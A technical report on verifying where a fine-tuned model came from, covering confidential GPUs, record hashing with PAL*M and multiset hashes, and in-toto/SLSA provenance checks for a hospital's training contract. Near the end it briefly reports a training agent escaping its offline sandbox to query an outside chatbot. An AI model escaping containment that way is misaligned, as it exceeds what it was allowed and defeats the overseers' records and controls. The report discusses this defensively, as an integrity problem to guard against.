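NVIDIA advertises that its GPUs in confidential mode reach up to 98% of the speed of an unprotected system. The test behind this figure ran a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, with confidential mode on and then off. Across 14 combinations of seven load levels and two input lengths, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, or about 4% on average, and the loss exceeded 2% in 12 of them. These losses are small, but NVIDIA measured them itself, using software it had helped to tune for this mode. The test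 also covered only inference, in which a finished model answers requests, and not training.

PAL\*M adds less than 11% overhead to common operations, but Chantasantitam and colleagues measured this against a machine that was already using TDX. The figure therefore includes the extra hashing and attestation but not the overhead of TDX itself. The hospital can't determine from either result how much longer protected fine-tuning takes than ordinary fine-tuning.

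NVIDIA attributes the slowdown to a delay each time the processor sends the GPU a unit of work and to a slower connection between the two. As a rough guess, both should matter little for the hospital's job if it fits on one GPU. A batch of 32 records with 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each is only about 256 kilobytes at eight bytes per token, and the 16 gigabytes of weights stay on the GPU, so little data crosses the connection. Training also tends to use large units of work, which spreads the delay over more arithmetic.

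The slowdown could be much larger for a job that doesn't fit in GPU memory. Some training programs save GPU memory by keeping part of the run's state in main memory, and they may move gigabytes over the encrypted connection at every step. Jobs that use several GPUs also have to move data between them. NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode in which one server hosts several CVMs with one GPU each. A run split across those CVMs would probably have to send its GPU-to-GPU traffic through encrypted buffers in main memory. A trainer could measure the slowdown for a particular job by timing a few hundred steps with confidential mode on and off.

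### Links within a server or rack

When several GPUs train one model, each usually processes part of the batch and works out how the weights should change. The GPUs then send each other their results and combine them. An attacker who can alter this traffic can change the weights while the program and the dataset still match their recorded hashes. So the connections between GPUs need protection too, and how much they get depends on the hardware generation.

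| NVIDIA generation | Largest protected unit | Traffic between its GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One server, with 8 GPUs and 4 switches assigned to a single CVM | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (HGX B200 and B300) | One server, with up to 8 GPUs assigned to a single CVM | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | One rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Within the rack's protected domain |

The first two rows are based on Nertney and Mandakolathur, and the third on NVIDIA's product page. On Hopper, the CVM has all eight GPUs to itself, so another customer's virtual machine cannot use the links between them. According to NVIDIA's announcement of this mode, attestation measures the switches as well as the GPUs. Since the traffic is unencrypted, the remaining danger is that someone with physical access could tap or alter the connections inside the server.

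Encrypted links on Blackwell took a while to reach users. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user set up a CVM with eight GPUs and found that NVLink, the fast connection between them, did not appear. Someone replied that support for the B200 would come in a later release, and a user eventually confirmed that it worked. In March 2026 Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced that it was running B200 servers in production with encrypted GPU links and attestation of both CPU and GPU, but the announcement does not describe a training run.

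NVIDIA has also extended confidential computing to servers without a hypervisor, launching Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). AI developers can use dedicated servers in another company's data centre without giving that company access to their models and data. The developer operates and checks the environment itself. That suits an AI company that distrusts its cloud provider, but in the hospital's case the contractor would operate the environment, so the hospital would need evidence that the measured software also restricts the contractor.

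### Links between machines

A large training run needs many servers or racks. Donaghy and colleagues used 48 GPUs. That many would fill six eight-GPU servers or fit in one Vera Rubin rack. A run on 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 of those servers or 139 of those racks.

NVIDIA's page on the Vera Rubin platform describes confidential computing across the full rack. Beyond the rack, machines communicate over InfiniBand or Ethernet networks. NVIDIA's latest design for controlling these networks uses a separate processor, called a DPU, which runs the cloud provider's software. NVIDIA says the provider can use the DPU to isolate customers from one another, even when they have whole servers to themselves. But the provider still sets the rules, so a buyer who suspects the provider's staff needs additional protection.

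The trainer's software could provide the missing protection. Before two CVMs exchange training data, each would check the other's quote and GPU tokens. They would then agree on a key and encrypt everything they send. AICert did this on a small scale when its client checked the server's attestation before sending it a job. In a large cluster, encryption could slow communication considerably, because network cards normally read GPU memory directly, and encrypted traffic might have to pass through the CVM first.

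With one confidential virtual machine per eight-GPU server, a run on 10,000 GPUs would produce 1,250 CPU quotes and 10,000 GPU tokens for the buyer to check. To reduce this work, one attested machine could act as coordinator, check all the others and put a hash of the full list of machines into its own quote. The buyer would then check only that quote, and an auditor could still go through the list. This only works if the certifier has examined the coordinator's code, since an error there could admit a machine that should have failed.

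### Failed machines and checkpoints

In a run that lasts for weeks on hundreds of servers, some servers will break down and the operator will replace them, so the machines that finish a model may not be the ones that started it. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, which is reasonable for a server that loads a model and then answers requests. In a long training run, evidence collected only at the start would omit every replacement, and a dishonest operator could fake a breakdown to bring in a machine with altered software. Each replacement has to pass the same checks before it receives any data, and the record should show at which step it joined.

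A breakdown also destroys the contents of the machine's protected memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the encryption keys disappear when a CVM shuts down or a GPU resets. To avoid starting again, training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a file containing everything needed to continue from a particular step. This includes the weights θ, the update rule's running averages s, the program's position in the dataset and the state of its random-number generator.

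The checkpoint usually goes to ordinary storage outside the TEE, where an operator could edit it or replace it with a checkpoint from another run. A trainer can detect this by recording the file's hash when it saves the checkpoint and checking the file against that hash when it resumes. Encrypting the checkpoint also keeps it secret. In NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, a key service releases a model's decryption key only to a machine that has passed attestation, and a trainer could protect its checkpoints in the same way.

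An old checkpoint from the same run is harder to deal with because its hash is genuine. An operator could return to step 10,000 several times, continue with different data each time and deliver the version they preferred. The record of that version could be accurate and still leave out the abandoned attempts. If the hospital wants to know about those attempts, the trainer has to log each restart in a file that the operator cannot edit.

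In PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues let a verifier link several quotes into a chain, in which the output of one operation is the input of the next. Each stretch of training between two breakdowns could be one link. Their definition of fine-tuning lists the starting model, tokenizer, settings and optional datasets as inputs, but not the running averages s. A trainer that resumes partway through would have to add s, because changing it changes every later update.

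### The size of attested training runs so far

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran PAL\*M on a single H100 GPU. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned three larger models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of parameters, and a dataset of about 52,000 instructions and responses. That job is very close in size to the hospital's. AICert's default machine also has one GPU, an older A100.

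Neither prototype split a training run across two machines, so neither tested attested links between servers or the replacement of a failed server. Other groups may have gone further. But training a large model from scratch is a big step up from these prototypes. Even the 1.61-billion-parameter run by Donaghy and colleagues used 48 times as many GPUs as PAL\*M, for almost a month.

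## Tying the training data and the weights to the run

Premise 3 of the hospital's argument requires the record to contain a digest of every input, and premise 4 requires the recorded output digest to match the delivered file. The training program has to compute these digests itself and put them in the quote's free field, the part that software can fill.

### Training inside an enclave

PAL\*M takes its method from its predecessor Laminator, which Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) describe in *LAMINATOR*. Laminator trains the model inside an SGX enclave, in these steps:

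1. The developer builds an enclave from Python, the PyTorch framework and a short script called a "measurer". A tool called Gramine lets these ordinary programs run in the enclave and includes their hashes in the enclave's measurement.
2. The measurer reads the dataset, the model's architecture and the training settings into protected memory, hashing the bytes as it reads them.
3. It trains the model.
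4. It hashes the finished model and writes a short text that lists the digests.
5. It puts a hash of that text into the quote's free field.

Laminator reads the dataset file once, so it trains on the same copy it hashed. If it closed the file after hashing and opened it again for training, the second read could return different data.

The verifier checks the quote, hashes the text and compares the result with the free field. It then looks up the enclave's measurement in a list of the statements each enclave may make. For example, an enclave written to report the ratio of men to women in a dataset may not attest to a training run. Duddu and colleagues wrote this list into the verifier's code, but a certifier could publish one alongside its reference values.

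Across six small models, hashing and attestation added at most 0.32% to training time in the enclave. In *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, a poster that preceded the paper, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier for 514 seconds and produced the proof in about 5 milliseconds.

The percentages are small partly because the training was slow. Laminator ran only on the CPU, and a text classifier with 2 million parameters took 59 hours to make five passes over 37,500 film reviews. The hospital's model has about 4,000 times as many parameters.

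### Data that stays on the disk

Laminator's approach to hashing also assumes that the dataset fits in protected memory. The hospital's records would fit easily. The CVM in Chantasantitam and colleagues' prototype had 128 gigabytes of memory, and the 52,000 instructions and responses they used for fine-tuning took up only about 85 megabytes. But the Pile, a public text collection for training language models, is over 800 gigabytes and would not fit.

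Training libraries handle large datasets by "memory-mapping" them. The file stays on disk, and the operating system fetches each record when the program reads it. Hugging Face's widely used library does this by default.

The disk, however, belongs to the host machine, not the CVM. Suppose the trainer hashes the whole dataset before training starts. The operator could supply the 50,000 genuine records for hashing, then substitute a forged one when the training program reads record 731. The recorded digest would match the genuine data, but the trainer would have learned from the forged record. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas, which records each stage of a model's life, hashes whole files and so risks this attack when a program samples records from the disk.

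The trainer can close the gap by hashing each record at the time it uses the record. It could chain the hashes, as a TPM does with its registers, but the result would depend on the order of the records. Training programs usually shuffle their data, so the buyer would have no fixed value for the dataset to compare the result with.

### A hash that ignores order

PAL\*M uses an incremental multiset hash, a construction that Dwaine Clarke and others published in 2003. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't count but repetitions do. The hash of a multiset M is

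MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here b runs over the distinct records, M_b is the number of times record b occurs, and h turns each record into a number. The multiplication is done in a finite field. When the field's size is a prime q, this means dividing each product by q and keeping the remainder.

As a toy example, let q be 101 and let three records have the hashes 5, 17 and 23. The trainer keeps a running product and multiplies it by each record's hash as it reads the record.

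| Reading order | After one record | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 17, 23 | 5 | 85 | 36 |
| 23, 5, 17 | 23 | 14 | 36 |
| 17, 23, 5 | 17 | 88 | 36 |

The last column is always 36, because 5 × 17 × 23 = 1,955, which leaves a remainder of 36 when divided by 101. If the operator alters the third record so that its hash becomes 24, the remainder is 20. If the trainer reads the first record twice, the remainder is 79, because 36 × 5 = 180. The trainer needs to keep only one number, however large the dataset is.

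A field this small offers no security, because the operator could replace the first two records with forgeries whose hashes are 2 and 93. Their product, 186, also leaves a remainder of 85, so the final product would still be 36. PAL\*M's prototype uses SHA-256 and a 2,048-bit prime. Finding matching forgeries should then be infeasible, because the construction's security depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently on ordinary computers.

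The product alone would let the operator choose the training order, because it would stay the same if the operator returned record 2 when the program requested record 1, and vice versa. The order can affect what a model learns, including how fairly it treats different groups. PAL\*M therefore joins each record to its index before hashing. The swap would then produce the factor h(record 2 with index 1), which isn't in the product for the correct order.

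The index stops the operator from changing the order, but the multiset hash doesn't identify the order in which the program requested the records. To determine that, the buyer needs the attested shuffling code and its random seed. PAL\*M's definition of training doesn't list the seed separately, so the trainer would have to include it among the settings it hashes. Even if the seed is recorded, the contractor could try many seeds and keep the result it liked best. The hospital could choose the seed itself and write it into the contract.

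### Several passes and other complications

Chantasantitam and colleagues state that their method requires the program to read every record exactly once, but many ordinary fine-tuning jobs go through the data several times. A trainer could start a new product for each pass and check that every pass ends at the same value.

For a program that uses only part of a dataset, they suggest a Merkle tree instead. The trainer's developer hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single "root" remains. The host supplies each record with the hashes needed to recompute the root, about 16 for a dataset of 50,000 records. This takes more work per record than the multiset hash, but it detects a forged record before the program trains on it. The multiset hash detects a forgery only at the end of the pass, when the product is wrong.

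The buyer may also have a digest that can't be compared with the one in the quote. A contract would probably give the SHA-256 digest of the dataset file, whereas the quote contains a multiset hash. PAL\*M offers a separate operation, called measurement binding, that reads the dataset, computes both values and includes them in a quote. This took 3.65 milliseconds per record in the tests, or about three minutes for 50,000 records. The hospital group has the records and can compute the multiset hash itself, but a later buyer who isn't allowed to see them would need measurement binding.

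### From the request to the quote

In PAL\*M, an initiator requests a job and the prover runs it. The hospital's contractor might be both. A job goes through these steps:

1. The prover's host starts a CVM from the PAL\*M image, and the TDX module measures it.
2. The initiator sends the name of the operation, a challenge and the inputs. For large files it can give a download location instead, or name a dataset that the prover already holds.
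3. The host saves everything to its disk, and the CVM reads it from there.
4. The CVM runs the operation, hashing the inputs as it reads them and the outputs when they are ready.
5. The CVM joins the operation's name, the challenge and the digests, and puts them in the quote's free field. This field has 64 bytes, enough for two SHA-256 digests, so a working trainer has to hash the joined list down to one value, as Laminator does, and send the list alongside.
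6. The prover returns the quote to the initiator, with the finished model unless that is confidential. The initiator passes them to the verifier.

The host could change any input in the third step. But the CVM hashes the data only after they arrive in protected memory, so the digests describe what the program used. After the verifier accepts the signature, the software measurements and the GPU token, it compares the digests with the values in the contract.

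The challenge is less useful here than in a live exchange, because the verifier may not appear until months later. Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp. A contractor who writes its own timestamps could give a false date, but the hospital cares much less about the date of a training run than about its contents.

For each operation, PAL\*M defines which items the CVM has to hash. The definition that covers fine-tuning fits the hospital's job closely:

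| Item hashed | In the hospital's job | Cheating that the hospital could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The base model named in the contract | A tampered or cheaper base model |
| Tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens | The base model's own tokenizer | A tokenizer that garbles certain words |
| Settings | Number of passes, size of each shift | Fewer passes than agreed |
| Type of operation | Fine-tuning | Some other change to the weights |
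| Dataset | The 50,000 records without names | Missing, added or altered records |
| Adapter (optional) | None | An add-on trained earlier on other data |
| Finished model | The delivered weights | A swap after training |

For training from scratch, the definition includes the model's architecture instead of a starting model. The weights begin as random numbers, which is another reason to record the seed.

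Unlike a sandbox that accepts any script, the trainer runs only functions from a fixed list, and the type of operation selects one of them. The hospital group doesn't have to read the contractor's code, because the certifier has already examined every function on the list. But a contractor with its own training method couldn't use that method until someone added it to the list.

PAL\*M treats removing the patients' names as a separate operation, called preprocessing. Its definition of preprocessing covers the original dataset, the processed dataset and the claim that a particular procedure turned the first into the second. The hospital would check that the processed dataset in the preprocessing quote has the same digest as the training dataset in the fine-tuning quote.

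### What hashing every record costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran each test five times on one H100 GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory. The results for memory-mapped datasets were:

| Job | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Overhead as a share of total time | Increase over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% | 1.4% |
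| Preprocessing a hundredth of BookCorpus | 236.12 s | 378.62 s | 37.64% | 60% |
| Computing statistics on all of BookCorpus | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 42.50% | 74% |

The fourth column gives the overheads as the paper reports them, with the extra time divided by the total time, including the extra. The last column divides the extra time by the baseline, which is the figure someone budgeting for a job would want. The two figures are nearly the same for training but differ greatly for preprocessing. The baseline already includes the time added by TDX.

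The percentages vary because hashing a record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds in every job, while the rest of the computation varies. Fine-tuning Llama takes about 311 milliseconds per record, so hashing adds less than 1%. Preprocessing takes about 4 milliseconds, so hashing adds more than 50%. A dataset's owner can hash it once and reuse the resulting evidence for every model trained on the data. Switching to a multiset hash based on elliptic curves reduced the measurement overhead by 47% in one test. The researchers tested a simple version that takes longer for some records than for others. Its timing could leak information, so they recommend it only for public data.

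The paper's headline figure is an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, but some of its results are higher. The overhead was 11.24% for testing Llama on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and 11.39% for a chat session of 50 prompts.

These problems should not affect the hospital, because a dataset of 85 megabytes can be loaded into protected memory, where the trainer hashes it once, as Laminator did. With the data in memory, hashing increased Llama's fine-tuning time from 268.30 to 268.81 minutes. Llama's two baselines, one with the data on disk and the other with it in memory, differ by ten minutes, so where the data was kept affected the running time more than hashing did.

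### What the formal proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a tool that searches for sequences of messages that would let an attacker defeat a stated goal. In their model, the attacker controls the network and the host machine. Tamarin found no way for this attacker to learn the signing keys, or to get a verifier to accept a quote unless the quoting enclave had checked the report behind it and signed it. It also confirmed that an accepted quote refers to a CVM image that the machine had loaded and to inputs that had reached protected memory.

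The Tamarin proof covers the messages exchanged but not the training code. Tamarin treats hashes and signatures as unbreakable and represents the whole training job as an abstract function, runOp. It can show that nobody replaced the result of runOp on its way to the verifier, but the certifier has to check whether the real Python program computes what its name implies. The Tamarin model also treats the CVM and the GPU as a single trusted unit and assumes that the CVM's software stays intact while it runs.

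For memory-mapped data, the Tamarin model assumes without proof the important step that two runs with the same multiset hash read the same records in the same order. The researchers prove by hand the property they need from the hash. The honest dataset has exactly one record for each index, so if the host supplied a wrong record and the product were still correct, two different multisets would have the same hash. Anyone who could arrange that could break the multiset hash.

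This shows that the records were genuine, but not the order in which they were used. In the Tamarin model, the program fetches the records in numerical order, so equal hashes do mean equal sequences. Real training shuffles the records, and different sequences can have the same hash, as when three sequences gave 36 in the toy example. So the model's conclusion that equal multiset hashes mean equal outputs doesn't carry over to shuffled training.

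A run on several machines needs more than this proof. The multiset hash extends easily to such a run, because the products for separate parts of the dataset can be multiplied together. If one machine reads the toy records 5 and 17 and another reads 23, their products are 85 and 23, and 85 × 23 again leaves 36. But the combined value doesn't cover the updates the machines sent each other, and one corrupted machine could spoil the weights on all of them. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

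### Hashing the finished weights

Premise 4 looks easier, because there is only one output and the trainer hashes it once. When training ends, the weights travel from the GPU to the CVM over their encrypted connection. The trainer has to hash the file there, in protected memory, before writing it to the host's disk. If it wrote the file first and read it back for hashing, the host could substitute another file in between, and the quote would then attest to the substitute.

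The digest also has to cover the exact bytes that the buyer receives. A contractor might innocently break the match by quantizing the weights after training, which compresses them by storing each number with fewer bits. PAL\*M can run quantization as a separate attested operation. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B this way took 812.92 seconds instead of 773.84. LoRA, the fine-tuning method in these tests, produces a small adapter file that the contractor can deliver separately or merge into the base model, so the record should make clear whether the digest describes the adapter or the merged model.

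Hashing a big file takes noticeable time. In PAL\*M's single-prompt test, hashing the model took up almost all the measurement time, and Llama's 15 gigabytes took about 27 seconds. At that rate, 100 gigabytes would take three minutes and a terabyte half an hour. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) similarly estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that hashing on a CPU takes several minutes for 100 gigabytes and tens of minutes for models approaching a terabyte.

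Half an hour of hashing adds little to a training run that lasted a month. It becomes a nuisance when the trainer hashes every checkpoint, because a checkpoint includes the update rule's running averages and can be several times the size of the weights. Hashing is slow partly because SHA-256 needs the result of each block before it can process the next, so extra processors can't share the work on a single file.

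Spoczynski and Melara propose to cut the file into chunks, hash many chunks at once on the GPU and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. If fine-tuning changes only some layers, the trainer can rehash the chunks that contain them and reuse the other hashes. The method also suits a trainer because the finished weights are already in the GPU's memory. Spoczynski and Melara calculate that the fastest GPU memory, at up to 3 terabytes per second, could allow checks of terabyte-sized models in seconds. This is a theoretical limit, and a file on disk must first be moved to the GPU. At the 32 gigabytes per second they give for that connection, moving 100 gigabytes would take at least three seconds.

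Their main security argument concerns the transfer of the base model to the GPU. If the CPU checks the model's digest and then sends the weights over an unprotected connection, an attacker can alter them after the check. Hashing the weights on the GPU would leave less opportunity for this, but would still require proof that the GPU ran the hashing program correctly. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation of this step as a future feature that depends on Intel's TDX Connect, an extension of TDX to devices such as GPUs. PAL\*M addresses the same attack by encrypting the connection to an attested GPU.

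Chunked hashing also requires a little more record-keeping. The root of a Merkle tree differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, and it changes with the chunk size. A record that uses a root has to state the chunk size and the order, or the hospital won't be able to reproduce the root.

### Inputs that appear during the run

The hospital's contract can identify 50,000 records by digest because they exist before training starts. But in reinforcement learning, the model generates much of the data during training, by producing answers called rollouts. A program or a second model, called a judge, scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the contractor improved the hospital's model by having it draft discharge summaries for a judge to grade. The run might produce hundreds of thousands of drafts, and nobody could publish a reference value for them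 in advance.

If the attested trainer generates the drafts itself, they follow from the weights, the prompts, the code and the seed, so they are not really new inputs. The trainer should still hash and keep them, because rounding differences could prevent anyone from generating exactly the same drafts later. Order also matters, because earlier batches of drafts shape the weights that generate later ones. A chain of hashes suits this better than a multiset hash, since there is no published value to match.

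Large runs may generate rollouts on separate machines, and those machines must then produce their own evidence. PAL\*M defines such evidence for a single answer, covering the prompt, the model, the tokenizer and the response. Hashing the model again for every answer would be very slow. Answering one prompt with Llama took 43.31 seconds instead of 14.54, mostly because the CVM hashed the whole model. When the CVM hashed the model once for 50 prompts, answering them all took 256.19 seconds instead of 227.02. In reinforcement learning the weights keep changing, so the generating machine would have to hash each new version it received.

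Producing a hardware quote for every answer would also take longer than signing each one in software. In tests by Duddu and colleagues, a hardware quote took 23 to 32 milliseconds and a software signature took less than 5. They suggest that the enclave create a signing key when it starts, include the public key in one quote, and sign each result with the private key.

A judge model affects the trained model's weights as much as the training data does, so the judge's own weights and grading instructions belong in the record. The trainer can hash them if the judge runs in an attested machine. If the judge is a commercial service on someone else's servers, the trainer can record only what it sent and what came back. The service's owner could replace the judge halfway through the run without the hospital knowing.

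Some models also learn to use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Web pages can change, so the trainer has to hash and store each result as it arrives. The encrypted connection to the website should also run all the way into the CVM, because otherwise the host could rewrite the page on the way. The contractor could still set up its own website and steer the model towards it, and the hospital would discover this only by reading the stored results.

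These measures work only if every outside message passes through the part of the trainer that records it. The model being trained may find another way out. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that in September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run escaped its offline environment and queried an outside chatbot. A reply that reaches the model this way can influence its rollouts, and through them the weights, without the record containing a digest of the reply. For such runs, the certifier would have to examine the trainer's network rules as closely as its hashing code, and the trainer would have to stop when something got past those rules.

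## The provenance record and how it is checked

By the end of a run, the trainer holds several digests, a quote and a GPU token. The hospital group can't tell from a digest's 64 hexadecimal characters whether it identifies the base model or the dataset, so the trainer has to put everything into a record whose layout the hospital's software can read. Software developers already use two formats together for this purpose, an outer one from in-toto and an inner one from SLSA.

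### The in-toto statement and the SLSA fields

In-toto is an open-source framework for recording the steps that produce a piece of software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a short document with a version label and three main parts:

- The subject lists the files that the statement is about, each with one or more digests. File names are optional, and software matches a file to the statement by digest alone.
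- The predicate type is a label for the kind of claim that follows, such as build provenance or the result of a vulnerability scan.
- The predicate is the claim itself.

The signer puts the statement in an envelope together with the signature. Sigstore's software handles in-toto statements this way.

If a file has several digests, in-toto counts it as a match when any one of them agrees. If a record listed both a SHA-256 digest and one from an older, broken hash function, an attacker who could forge a file with the same weak digest would pass the check. In-toto leaves the producer and consumer to agree on acceptable algorithms, so the hospital's software should accept only strong ones.

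For build provenance, the predicate follows SLSA's format. The build type identifies the process that ran and defines how to interpret the other fields. External parameters are the customer's choices, which the verifier has to check because SLSA treats them as untrusted. Internal parameters are the platform's choices, which the verifier doesn't need to check because it trusts the platform. Resolved dependencies are the files the run used, and the builder identity identifies the platform. The predicate also includes run details such as a run number, start and finish times, and byproducts such as logs.

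SLSA records names and digests separately. If the contractor requests a base model by name, the name goes under external parameters and the digest of the downloaded file goes under resolved dependencies. Docker is a tool for packaging software in containers, and its *SLSA definitions* gives a similar example, a record that lists version 3.17 of a small operating system with the digest of the copy the build used. Someone can later attach the same version label, or the same name on a model hub, to different contents, and the digest reveals the change.

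SLSA's format requires only the build type, external parameters and builder identity. A record with no input digests could therefore be valid SLSA provenance, so a certifier of trainers would have to require more than the format does.

### A record for the hospital's model

The table shows a compact record for the hospital's fine-tuning job. The values are made up, and the digests are cut to four characters.

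| Field | Entry | Who defines the field |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Finished weights, SHA-256 41c9… | in-toto |
| `predicateType` | SLSA provenance, version 1 | in-toto |
| `buildType` | Fine-tuning, version 1 | SLSA |
| `externalParameters` | Names of the base model and dataset; 3 passes; batch size 32; learning rate 0.00001; seed 4417 | SLSA, but the names of the settings are invented |
| `internalParameters` | One GPU; driver version; 16-bit arithmetic | SLSA, but the names of the settings are invented |
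| `resolvedDependencies` | Base model 7be0…; tokenizer c25d…; dataset e83a…; container image 0f96… | SLSA |
| `builder.id` | The certifier's page for release 2.3 of the trainer | SLSA, but the link to a certifier is invented |
| `metadata` | Run number, start time, finish time | SLSA |
| `byproducts` | Digest of the log of restarts | SLSA |
| `trainer_quote` | The quote from the Intel processor | Invented for this example |
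| `trainer_gpuToken` | The token from the NVIDIA GPU | Invented for this example |

The dataset entry is a SHA-256 digest, since the hospital's records fit in protected memory. A larger dataset would need a multiset hash, which SLSA's format can record because it accepts digests labeled with other algorithm names.

The contractor could also replace the long list of settings with a single configuration file. SLSA recommends this because the verifier then has only one file to compare. If the contract includes the same file, the hospital can compare the two digests, but a mismatch won't show which setting differs.

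SLSA lets platforms add fields like the last two, whose names begin with the vendor's name and an underscore. Software that doesn't recognise an added field ignores it. SLSA also advises that removing an added field should never turn a rejection into an acceptance. The hospital's software must therefore reject any record without a quote. If it checked quotes only when it found them, a contractor with a bad quote could delete it to get the record accepted.

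### Connecting the signature to the chip

An ordinary build platform signs its records with a long-lived company key, which an employee could misuse. A trainer can avoid that risk by creating the key inside the TEE:

1. The trainer generates a new key pair in protected memory.
2. It fills the first 32 bytes of the quote's free field with a hash of the public key and the other 32 with the hospital's challenge, then requests the quote.
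3. It trains the model and hashes the inputs and output.
4. It writes the statement, including the quote and the GPU token, and signs it with the private key.
5. It erases the private key.

The quote shows that the measured software put that public key in the free field. If the certifier has confirmed that the software never releases the private key, only that software could have signed the record. This prevents the contractor from attaching the quote from an honest run to a record signed with a different key.

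*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for running finished models on private data, where one attested key replaces a separate hardware attestation for each answer. A trainer produces so few records that avoiding separate attestations hardly matters, but using a key gives each record an ordinary signature that existing in-toto software can check.

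PAL\*M doesn't need the extra key, because the quote that contains its digests serves as the signature. This is simpler, and there is no private key to protect in the trainer's memory. But software written for in-toto signatures would need changes to read the quote, and the record can't contain the quote because the quote depends on the record's hash.

### What the builder identity should mean

In SLSA's format, the builder identity stands for everything the buyer has to trust for the run and the record to be correct, including software, hardware and staff. How detailed the identity should be is "a judgement call", but a company's name would be too vague for a trainer, because the same company might run a certified release, an uncertified test version and a mode with GPU protection switched off. SLSA requires separate identities for modes with different security.

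The identity should instead lead to a page where the certifier lists the measurements of one release. The hospital can compare that list with the quote. If the contractor changes a line of the trainer's code, the measurement changes even though the company's name stays the same. Under SLSA, the page behind a builder identity should already explain how accurate and complete the record's fields are. A certifier could also use the page to promise a complete list of dependencies, which SLSA doesn't require.

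However, existing verification software would not recognise the trainer's key. Under SLSA's *Build* guidance on verifying artifacts, each verifier keeps a list of trusted pairs of signer and builder, with the level it trusts each pair to reach. A newly created key can't be on that list, and unlisted pairs default to level 1, so a record backed by hardware could get the same rating as one that is trivial to forge.

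One solution is to modify the software so that it can read quotes. Alternatively, the certifier could check the quote and issue a short-lived certificate for the key. This would require fewer changes to existing software, but the hospital would then have to trust the certifier's check of each run as well as its review of the code.

### Checking the record step by step

SLSA's guidance is to check the signature on the envelope first, then the subject, the predicate type, the builder and the parameters. Chantasantitam and colleagues start with the attestation quote. If a record has both a signed envelope and a quote, the hospital must check the quote first, because it has no other reason to trust the key that signed the envelope.

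| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| 1. The quote's signature traces back to Intel | There is no evidence that a genuine chip took part, and the record is only the contractor's claim |
| 2. The quote contains the hospital's challenge | The quote may come from an earlier run |
| 3. The measurements match the reference values from the certifier and Intel | Unapproved software produced the record, perhaps a doctored trainer or an update that the certifier hasn't reviewed |
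| 4. The quote contains the hash of the signing key | Someone may have attached a genuine quote to a record made elsewhere |
| 5. The signature fits the record | Someone altered or damaged the record after signing |
| 6. The GPU token is valid, with confidential mode on and acceptable firmware | The GPU may have returned false results |
| 7. The delivered weights have the digest in the subject | The record is about a different file |
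| 8. The predicate type, build type and builder are the expected ones | The hospital may misread the other fields, or another mode of the trainer ran |
| 9. The external parameters match the contract, with nothing extra | The trainer ran a different job from the one ordered |
| 10. The dependency digests match the contract | The run used the wrong base model, tokenizer, dataset or container image |

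Check 6 fails if the GPU token is missing. Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on this rule to catch an operator who assigns an unprotected GPU to the job. At check 9, an unfamiliar entry such as `extra_data` should cause a rejection even if every expected setting is correct. SLSA treats check 10 as optional, but it should be required here because the dataset is one of the dependencies.

Some failures have innocent causes. For example, check 7 fails if the contractor compressed the weights after training, and a record of the compression would fix the problem. A failure at check 10 after all the earlier checks have passed is more serious, because it gives the hospital hardware-backed evidence that the training used a different dataset from the one in the contract. A dishonest contractor would try to withhold a provenance record that showed this, so the contract should treat a missing record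 as a failed delivery.

The ten checks don't detect every change inside the TEE. According to *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, an attacker may replace a model's weights after the software has measured them. Check 7 would catch a swap of the finished file, but it would miss an attacker with access to the trainer's memory who swapped the base model after it was hashed and before it was used.

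### Where the expected values come from

All of these checks compare the record with something the hospital already has, so the hospital must decide in advance what a correct record looks like. SLSA describes three ways to set the expected values for ordinary software. The verifier can accept the first version of a package and look for differences in later ones, the producer can state the values, or the source repository can contain them.

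None of these suits the hospital well. It is buying a single model, so it has no earlier version to compare. If the contractor stated the expected values after training, it could describe whatever it had done. The contract is a better place for these values, because both sides agree on it before the run. A second hospital that buys the same model later would need a copy of those terms. Without one, it could only learn what the contractor did and decide whether that was acceptable.

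The model hub could also run the checks when the contractor uploads the model. SLSA recommends this for software packages because it protects everyone who downloads them. The hub's checks would not protect the hospital from a dishonest hub, so the hospital should still run its own after downloading.

### Chains of records

Each record covers one operation, so to trace the model further back, the hospital needs a record for each operation and a way to connect them. If the contractor also quantizes the fine-tuned model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, the full history has four records.

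| Operation | Output | What is lost without its record |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 50,000 records without names | Evidence that the contractor used the agreed procedure to remove the names |
| Pretraining of the base model | Base model | Evidence of how the developer made the base model |
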